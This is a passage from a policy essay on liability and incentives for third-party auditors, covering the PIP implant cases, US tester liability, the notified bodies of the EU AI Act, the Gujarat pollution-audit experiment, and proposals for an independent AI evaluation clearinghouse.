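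If assessors have a duty to act only once they have evidence of a problem, they can benefit from not looking for it. If PIP's purchases counted as evidence only once an auditor had read about them, an auditor who skipped the stock records would be safer in court than one who read them and failed to follow up. It therefore matters a great deal whether courts ask what the auditor noticed or what a careful auditor would have noticed, and the French and German cases differed on this question.

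### Liable in France, cleared in Germany

The French litigation changed direction several times. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that in 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland and a French company in the same group liable. The court provisionally awarded 1,700 women €3,400 each, and TÜV Rheinland had to pay €5.8 million. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault, and according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the women were supposed to repay the money. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. Meanwhile, the Toulon court had ruled in a second case. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reported that the court awarded each plaintiff €3,000 in an action that covered 20,000 victims in 14 countries.

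In 2021 the French appeal courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. The Versailles court ruled in the company's favour in January, according to the company's lawyer. In February the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held the company liable, admitting 13,456 claimants and rejecting 6,205. The Paris court also held it liable in May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

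The Cour de cassation ruled on these judgments on May 25, 2023. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability. TÜV Rheinland's statement, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), stresses that the court quashed part or all of the appeal judgments and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon. Both accounts have some basis, since the court quashed parts of the judgments but its reasoning on the auditors' conduct went against TÜV Rheinland. In one of the rulings, the Cour de cassation (2023) dates PIP's use of unauthorized gel from late 2002 and faults the auditors for missing inconsistencies in the stock records at an audit in November 2004, almost two years before the start of the period for which the Paris court had held the company liable.

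Two further rulings followed in January and June 2024. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarizes them as holding that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections, either unannounced or prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. The May 2023 decisions, issued ten years after the first Toulon judgment, had left parts of the case to the Lyon court, where the losing side could appeal again.

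Schmitt lost in Germany because the Bundesgerichtshof (2017) had to accept the lower court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached no duty. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether a patient could ever sue a notified body. It decided that question in 2020, when a health insurer claimed €50,287 for operations on 26 women with PIP implants. It held that the women had no rights under TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP. Its reasons were that they hadn't chosen the implants because of the certification, which they couldn't see, and that the CE mark was a legal condition for selling the product rather than a special seal of quality. But the court held that patients could sue for negligence, since the law gave notified bodies their duties in order to protect patients.

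The court reasoned partly from incentives. If claims were possible only under the contract, a manufacturer could sue a notified body for being too strict, but patients could not sue it for being too lenient. The court also pointed out that the state can be liable when an agency approves a medicine carelessly. A private company doing a similar job in place of an agency would otherwise escape that risk.

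The court sent the case back to Nuremberg to find out whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless. The insurer alleged that irregularities found at PIP in 1996 had continued until 2004, and that TÜV Rheinland hadn't reacted to problems found in 2001 and again from 2004 to 2007. TÜV Rheinland denied all of this. In November 2023 it announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 dismissals. German patients had won the right to sue notified bodies but, by TÜV Rheinland's account, never won a case over PIP. TÜV Rheinland presented the German courts as unanimous and left out the 2020 ruling, which had gone against it on the law.

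So the courts applied the same EU duty to the same visits and reached opposite results, and a patient's chances depended heavily on the country where she sued. Many women also couldn't get compensation from PIP itself, which filed for insolvency in 2011. Its insurance covered harm only in French territory, and as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, the EU court decided in 2020 that this limit wasn't indirect discrimination by nationality.

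### Surprise visits and joint assessments

Seven weeks after *Schmitt*, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021. It turned several of the old options into duties. A notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year. It must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, it must also check essential materials and, where appropriate, whether the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. As a rule, the same lead auditor may not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

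One surprise visit in five years is still infrequent. If the notified body picks the date at random, there is about a 40% chance that a visit falls during a two-year fraud. PIP used the wrong gel for more than seven years, so it would probably have had at least one surprise visit in that time.

The EU also changed how governments approve notified bodies. National authorities used to decide largely alone, and an authority might go easy on a company that brought business to its country. Under the regulation, a joint team with a representative of the Commission and experts from other member states also reviews each applicant's documents and inspects its premises. Joint teams return for periodic reassessments. The national authority still designates the body. This is similar to the peer evaluation of accreditation bodies, except that the Commission takes part.

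The regulation requires notified bodies to carry insurance that fits the risk of the devices they certify. It does not create a European right to sue them, so a patient harmed in another case like PIP would again depend on national law.

### Suing a tester in the United States

American courts faced the question much earlier, and UL was one of the first defendants. In January 1963 Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at an apartment complex in Virginia when a fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. Its label carried UL's name and the word "Inspected". UL argued that it had neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no contract with Hempstead, his employer or the colleague who was using it.

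In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a federal district judge in Delaware found no earlier decision on whether a testing company could be liable to a stranger. He turned to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under its section 324A, someone who takes on a service needed to protect other people can be liable for physical harm if a lack of reasonable care increases the risk. UL, the testing company, claimed that it didn't approve designs. The judge called this "straining at words" because UL tested products against its own safety requirements and then listed them. Local fire officials could rely on that listing when they decided which extinguishers an apartment building needed.

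The ruling only let the case go to trial. The judge assumed, for the purposes of UL's motion, that UL had been careless, while UL blamed bad brazing at the factory. UL had written the requirements as well as done the tests, and the judge observed that it knew, or should have known, what materials and construction would make an extinguisher safe. A standard setter that sells assessments may therefore find it hard to blame a weak standard on someone else.

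Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal considered a seal that consumers were supposed to notice. A woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal and slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. She sued Hearst, the publisher, alleging that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The court held that a company that profits from endorsing a product owes ordinary care to buyers who rely on the endorsement. The seal came with a promise of a replacement or refund, but that didn't limit Hearst's liability for an injury. The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had been careful, because Hearst had at most claimed to examine samples, and a good design can still produce one bad pair of shoes. The ruling came early in the case, before anyone had proved that the shoes were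 dangerous.

Under these cases, an injured person doesn't need a contract with the tester but must prove that the tester was careless, that the carelessness helped cause the injury, and that the injury was physical. Someone who sues over a misleading seal, as in *Hanberry*, must also show that she relied on it. Hempstead claimed that UL had increased the risk, so he didn't have to prove that he had read its label. Some later courts have made such claims harder to win by deciding that a tester who merely misses an existing defect hasn't increased the risk.

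California courts have also read *Hanberry* narrowly. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised, and remarked that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision of its kind. In a 2021 appeal about chicken with a third-party certification, which Alexi reproduces in part, the judges quoted the trial court's observation that the plaintiff had found no case holding a producer liable just because the outside standards it followed "were lax". Courts might treat a certifier differently from a producer, but the observation suggests that a careless test is easier to challenge in court than a weak standard.

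The requirement of physical harm would exclude many victims of AI. A woman who is turned down for a job because an audited hiring system ranks women too low has lost income but has no physical injury. American law has a separate rule for financial loss caused by careless information, but it mainly protects the limited group of people the information was meant to guide, such as a lender who asked to see audited accounts. It may not protect the job applicant, who probably never saw the audit.

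### Would liability improve AI evaluations?

Liability can give an evaluator a reason to be strict that its client doesn't provide, as the insurers' losses once did for UL. It could work even if buyers can't tell good evaluators from bad ones, because the people who were harmed are the ones who sue.

The threat of liability works best when courts can recognize carelessness. In the PIP case, French judges could compare two quantities of gel. In AI, competent government institutes have obtained clearly different scores from the same model on the same questions, so a wrong result doesn't show that the evaluator did poor work. Expert witnesses would disagree, and evaluators wouldn't know what the courts expected of them. A regulator could help by setting minimum duties, such as confirming which version customers use, keeping complete logs and following up on unexplained results. Evaluators that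 did all of these would have a reasonable defense even if they missed a problem, but would have trouble defending themselves if they skipped one.

The size of the potential damages is a bigger difficulty. After the 2018 ruling in France, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a lawyer for PIP's victims estimated damages of €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, or €6 billion in total. Few assessors could pay that. Suppose a small AI evaluator has $1 million in assets and $10 million of insurance, and a model it carelessly approved causes losses of $500 million. The evaluator would be ruined whether the court ordered it to pay $20 million or the full amount, and the victims would recover about 2% of their losses. Raising its liability above $11 million would therefore not make it more careful or get its victims more money.

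More insurance would raise that limit. But insurers have little experience of AI losses and may charge a lot or exclude the worst cases. If they did sell the cover, they would have their own reason to check how evaluators work, as the fire insurers once checked wiring.

Liability could hurt small evaluators even if they never lost a case. TÜV Rheinland has defended itself in the PIP litigation in at least five countries for more than ten years, and a company of twenty people might not survive the legal fees from one such lawsuit. If evaluators had unlimited liability, more of the work would probably go to large certification companies, which can afford lawyers but whose work is mostly auditing procedures. Developers and regulators might then lose the specialists who know how to make a model misbehave. The PIP litigation doesn't show whether this would happen, since TÜV Rheinland was a large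 company and stayed in business. It also can't show whether liability made notified bodies more careful, because the EU tightened their duties during the same years.

Evaluators can also protect themselves by promising less. TÜV Rheinland's main defense was that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not its products, and in *Hanberry* the court examined what the seal meant to buyers. An evaluator worried about lawsuits might report only that a model refused 97% of a fixed list of dangerous requests on a certain day. That might be true but wouldn't much help a hospital deciding whether to let the model answer patients. Narrowing reports somewhat would be an improvement, because AI certificates already tend to sound broader than the testing they are based on. To prevent too much narrowing, a regulator or buyer would have to specify what the report must cover.

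Another remedy for the imbalance that worried the Bundesgerichtshof is to protect evaluators from their clients. A law could stop a developer from suing an evaluator over an honest negative finding, or from using a contract to keep the finding secret. This would cost small evaluators nothing, but it wouldn't compensate victims, so it could only supplement liability for carelessness.

On balance, the cases support making evaluators liable for carelessness up to a limit they must insure, and liable without limit if they knowingly issue a false report. The limit could rise with the size of the contract, so that a start-up could take small jobs without buying as much insurance as a multinational. The developer should remain liable for the rest, since it built the system and usually has more money. California's legislators considered protecting developers from some lawsuits if an approved evaluator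 had certified their systems, but dropped that protection from SB 813. Had they kept it, victims might have been able to sue only the evaluator.

### The AI Act's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses notified bodies to assess some of the systems it classifies as high-risk. The detailed technical requirements are supposed to come from harmonized standards, which the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these standards, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC don't sell certification themselves, but some of their national members do, including BSI, so writing standards and selling assessments are not fully separate.

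Far fewer systems need a notified body than the term "high-risk" suggests. The Act treats high-risk systems in three ways:

- AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and most of the other sensitive fields that the Act lists needs no outside assessment. The provider checks its own system and declares that it complies.
- Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonized standards or if none exist. Otherwise the provider can choose to check the system itself. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place.
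- AI that is part of a product already under EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure. If the device needs a notified body, the same assessment also covers the AI requirements.

Under the EU AI Act, a company selling software that ranks job applicants can assess the product itself, although a biased ranking could harm thousands of people. The Act's drafters said they allowed this because certifiers had little experience with AI outside ordinary products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more systems later. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones, and notified bodies have no role in the Act's rules for them.

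Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, except that they may use systems they need for their own work. They also may not do anything that threatens their independent judgment, particularly consultancy. This is stricter than the practice of UL Solutions, which publicly describes its AI service as offering advice alongside certification. Article 31 also requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The provider still chooses its notified body and pays the fee.

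Each member state designates its own notified bodies. An authority in that state examines the applicant, or has the national accreditation body do so, and then notifies the Commission and the other states, which have a short period to object. DATUREX's *Recital 126* reproduces the Act's summary of what applicants must show: independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity. The Act has no counterpart to the joint teams that examine notified bodies for medical devices. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence, but by then the body may already have issued certificates.

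Designation started late. States were supposed to name the responsible authorities by August 2, 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that some hadn't formally done so a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* described how this affects assessors, who can't apply until there is an authority to apply to. The number of notified bodies will change as states approve more applicants. Article 35, which DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* reproduces, requires the Commission to keep a public list of them and of the work that each may do. Providers can get a current count from that list and should check it before hiring a body, because one approved for medical devices isn't necessarily approved for biometrics.

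Where the Act does require a notified body, it gives that body powers better suited to checking AI than TÜV Rheinland's powers at PIP were to checking implants. The notified body can examine training and test data, including remotely, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. After certification, though, the Act resembles the old directive more than the 2017 regulation. The notified body must audit the provider periodically and "may" carry out additional tests, but it doesn't have to arrive unannounced or compare the system on sale with the one it approved. A provider that switched models between audits would therefore be less likely to be caught than an implant maker is now.

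None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers postponed the rules because both the standards and the national authorities were late. The delay gives would-be notified bodies more time to hire people who can test AI, but they must pay those people for longer before any provider is obliged to become a client.

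## Who pays the auditor: a pollution-audit experiment and its use for AI

Under the AI Act, as in most of the systems described so far, the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. Leaving conscience and professional pride aside, an evaluator in that position gains financially from honesty only if

p × L > F

Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, L is what the evaluator then loses, and F is the value of the business it keeps by pleasing the client. L includes lost customers, lost accreditation and any damages a court awards. If F is $2 million and p is 5%, L must exceed $40 million for the expected loss to be greater than F.

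The small evaluator in the earlier liability example has only $11 million in assets and insurance, so it can't lose that much, and p would have to exceed 18% for honesty to be more profitable. A regulator can raise p by checking evaluators' work, raise L with penalties (up to what the evaluator can pay), or reduce F by not letting clients choose their evaluators.

The inequality assumes that auditors file false reports deliberately, but they may not. Psychological research suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they want to. Penalties might do little to reduce this bias, but cutting the financial tie to the client could weaken it. Economists have tested that remedy, along with several others, on pollution auditors in India.

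### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that few people trusted. Government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat, so in 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

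The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

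An auditor who did take them would have lost money or customers. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN has the same worry about AI, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) presents rules for auditors partly as a way to protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants that they found eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

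- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges weren't allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they had no business to win from it.
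- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' checks. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

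Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The reform can't have worked just by attracting more honest firms, because firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. Some misreporting remained, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

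Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

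The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think the readings were real, because these plants had long records of violations.

### Which part worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three together. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately. In the inequality, assignment and central payment reduced F, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with its business. Back-checks raised p. Incentive pay added to L, but an auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees per audit this way.

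There is weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as incentive pay began, which suggests that the money made auditors more accurate. But all the auditors in the new system got incentive pay at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients in that system was back-checked, perhaps because they realized that those plants could be back-checked too.

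Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract clients through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors with too little money to do the measurements. This argument is plausible but not proven. A government that adopts only one or two of the four parts can't assume it will get the same results.

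*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the funder, gives preliminary results from a separate part of the same trial that doubled government inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction.

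Back-checks were well suited to Gujarat because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and expect a comparable reading. Auditing there was also extremely bad, so reform had a lot to improve. AI evaluators who run real tests but choose convenient ones would be harder to catch, and perhaps harder to change.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

The United States faced the same conflict in company auditing and still let companies pay their own auditors. Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships outside its accounts to hide debt and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts until shortly before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

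Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's fees, since its worldwide revenue was over $9 billion. For the firm as a whole, protecting Enron made financial sense only if the chance of exposure was tiny. But the Houston partners who worked on the account depended on it for much more of their income and standing than the firm did. An evaluator's total revenue can therefore make it look safer than it is, because the risk depends on how much the people who write the report rely on the client.

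Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misinstructed the jury, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A penalty that large should frighten auditors, but prosecutors may hesitate to use it again because only four big accounting firms remain.

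Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars a company's auditor from selling it bookkeeping, the design of financial systems, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. The auditor can still do tax work if the audit committee of the company's board approves. That committee, rather than the executives, now hires the auditor, and the audit firm must replace the partner in charge of the audit every five years. The bans reduce F by removing the kind of income that made up more than half of what Enron paid Andersen, but the company still pays the audit fee.

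To raise p, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors examine the records of selected audits but don't repeat the audits. Public companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an auditor's client can't stop paying because it dislikes an inspection.

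It's hard to tell from trends alone whether audits improved, because the same act also made executives certify their accounts and increased the penalties for fraud. Among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because some countries refused its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. This is fairly good evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter, though countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways.

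Inspectors also keep finding poor work. The PCAOB concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* calls the American system, in which private bodies write accounting and auditing standards under a regulator's oversight, "relatively effective".

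Neither the bans nor the inspections changed who pays. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, objects in *Accounting's Big Lie* that companies still choose, pay and can fire their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays matters. The same article cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

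The rules also need continuing political support. The Trump administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports calls for the board to protect auditors' independence as private equity firms buy stakes in accounting firms. A newsletter, *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals*, accuses the SEC of trying to dismantle protections. It also implies that business alliances have left only one accounting firm free to sign Anthropic's accounts. This kind of conflict is likely to spread because AI developers sell their products to the professions that might audit them.

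### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to stop AI developers from choosing their own auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, they ask Congress to create a nonprofit that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign the audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that tests AI models, would approve the nonprofit's rules and standards, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

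The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* also includes the memo's text, which details the mechanism. A developer that wants an audit pays the clearinghouse a fee from a published schedule, based on its revenue, research budget, model size and the thoroughness of the audit. Public-interest developers might pay nothing. The clearinghouse then picks an accredited auditor by lottery or rotation, and its staff have no say in the choice. After the audit, the auditor receives a payment from the pool based on the work involved, not on the developer's fee.

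Suppose a developer wants to test whether its new model can help with cyberattacks. Today it might call the evaluator that was easiest to work with last time. Under the proposal, it would pay, say, $1 million into the pool and get whichever qualified evaluator came up next. That evaluator would not lose its next assignment over a harsh report, so F would fall to the value of whatever else it hoped to sell the developer, and conflict-of-interest rules could cover those sales.

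After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to study a similar system, in which a board would assign credit raters to complex securities, and to set it up unless the SEC found a better one. After the study, the SEC declined to create the board. The Gujarat experiment therefore remains the best evidence for assignment, and the clearinghouse would copy only part of what the researchers did there.

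The clearinghouse would copy Gujarat's random assignment and central payment. It would also review auditors' performance and could suspend their accreditation, but Garcia and Siegel Singh don't specify what share of audits would be repeated, and they don't link pay to accuracy. An evaluator would get the same fee for a quick, shallow audit as for a good one, and would keep more of it. The developer would have no reason to complain about a shallow audit that found nothing. Gujarat tested its reforms only together, so Congress would take a considerable risk by leaving out back-checks.

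Independence also doesn't guarantee that auditors get access or that their results are published, two problems that *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists alongside client payment. The proposal would set access requirements, but it is inconsistent about publication. Its text describes a public repository of redacted audit results, while its table of the clearinghouse's functions lists only aggregate, anonymous results. A hospital choosing a model could use the redacted results but would learn little from the aggregate ones.

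### What could go wrong with it

Developers could decline to take part, since the scheme is voluntary unless a later law requires audits, though its designers want federal agencies to buy only from developers that participate. A developer that expects a bad result could instead choose and hire its own evaluator outside the clearinghouse. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30% of the plants didn't submit one in a given year.

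Voluntary fees would also bring F back, this time at the level of the clearinghouse. Suppose ten developers pay a total of $40 million a year into the pool and the two largest provide half of it. If both dislike the auditors' strictness and threaten to leave, the clearinghouse could lose $20 million a year. Its staff would have a reason to loosen the standards, much as the accreditor ACICS had a reason to keep the large college chains that paid its fees. The PCAOB avoids this problem because companies can't opt out of its fee.

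Scarce expertise is a harder problem, because changing who pays doesn't create more experts. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* quotes Anthropic as telling the government that people skilled at attacking models currently work inside private AI labs. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that small auditors depend on grants or clients' fees and struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A reliable flow of assignments could help them hire, but the assignments would have to pay well. The Gujarat researchers paid auditors almost twice what control plants did.

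A small pool of evaluators can also make random assignment predictable. Forty-two audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample in the first year, but only a few organizations could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Garcia and Siegel Singh suggest drawing names without replacement to spread the work evenly. With three qualified evaluators, everyone would know the last name in each cycle before the draw, and a developer could time its request to get the evaluator it preferred. Drawing from the full pool each time would prevent this but would give some evaluators more work than others.

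Random assignment can match evaluators and models badly. A firm that is good at finding bias in hiring software may not know how to test whether an agent can break into a network. To prevent such mismatches, the clearinghouse would accredit auditors for particular specialties and levels of thoroughness, and draw only from those qualified for the job. But every added qualification shrinks the list, until the draw is hardly random. Changing evaluators often also adds work, because each new one has to learn the developer's systems and get secure access to confidential material. Assigning an evaluator for two or three years and then replacing it would probably be a good compromise, since the developer still couldn't reward leniency with a renewal.

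The clearinghouse's designers say that mechanical assignment makes it very hard to capture. That's true of the draw, but people would still decide who is accredited, what the fees are and which conflicts disqualify an evaluator. A developer that can't choose its auditor has more reason to lobby over who gets onto the list, and established auditors would lobby too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House's recent accord with AI companies. It's a good question, but she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and strict entry rules would help protect such firms from new competitors.

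Political pressure could reach the clearinghouse through CAISI. Garcia and Siegel Singh admit that CAISI and its parent agency lack the SEC's tradition of independent oversight, and they would eventually move the job to an independent digital regulator. They also expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, so a new regulator might not be much better protected.

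The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign and pay them, investigate complaints and publish the results. Combining these roles is less dangerous than letting a standard setter sell assessments, because the clearinghouse wouldn't test models and CAISI would control the standards. But if the clearinghouse discovered that an auditor had missed obvious flaws for two years, it might prefer to handle the matter quietly, since it would otherwise have to admit that it had accredited that auditor and sent it to a dozen developers. Suspending one of three qualified auditors would also delay audits for which developers had already paid.

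Congress could reduce this conflict by having another body do the back-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and publish how often the results disagree. It could also assign funding and accreditation to separate bodies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a simpler pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, with published criteria for assessors, such as experience in attacking models and good security. An independent manager would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Such a fund would be easier to start than the full clearinghouse, and a private group could start one without waiting for Congress.

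These details could decide whether the scheme is worth having. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, if a developer paid into a government-supervised pool and a lottery assigned it a weak evaluator, its certificate would look more impressive than if it had hired the same evaluator itself.

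### Should the government do the testing?

If a government agency tests the models, developers can't take their business elsewhere, and the agency doesn't need their fees. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine audit systems, nearly all of them American, to see when governments do the audits themselves. The systems included those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, large online platforms and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

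Public bodies were more involved where failures could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking a company's claims was expensive and where the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, for example, public bodies help develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

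Stein and colleagues conclude that for advanced AI, public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and security, and could test models from the outside as a user would. For example, a government team would examine whether a model's internals show signs of hidden knowledge about weapons, while a private firm would check whether the developer follows its own safety procedures.

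The nine cases show what governments do, but the researchers didn't measure whether any of the audits were effective. They assumed that an audit system works well when its auditors suit the risks, and they found their pattern in only nine industries. Governments may have taken over aviation safety because flying was dangerous, or because crashes made headlines. The study's support for public testing of the riskiest AI comes mainly from its reasoning, which is fairly strong. An agency can handle classified information about weapons that a private evaluator may not be allowed to see, and only a handful of developers make frontier models, so there are few enough for an agency to test.

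Public testers have failed too. Gujarat's court turned to private auditors because public inspections weren't working, and PIP fooled French government inspectors as well as TÜV Rheinland. A public agency would also have to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff.

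Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a cheaper version, in which federally funded research centers would do the testing. These centers are nonprofits that work mainly for a government sponsor and may not take money from the developers they assess. The Defense Department would pay for them, and the director of the National Security Agency would make the final decision about each model. The memo estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That is about $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation once the centers are running.

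This would only partly separate the testers from the official who decides, because that official would also help set the secret benchmarks and the agency's parent department would sponsor the testers. Secrecy would make mistakes hard for outsiders to spot. It may be unavoidable for tests that involve weapons, but a classified report is no use to most buyers of AI, who want to know about ordinary failures.

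The government can also combine public and private testing by checking private evaluators' work. NTIA recommended that the federal government build enough capacity to serve as a backstop for independent auditors. A public laboratory that could do 15 evaluations a year could repeat one in five of 75 private audits. If each repeat had an even chance of exposing a false report, p would be 10%, twice the figure in the opening example. An evaluator with $2 million of business at stake would then need to fear losing $20 million, which is still more than a small evaluator can lose. If assignment also cut the business at stake to $200,000, a loss of just over $2 million would be enough.

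## Companies that own an AI standard or benchmark and sell testing against it

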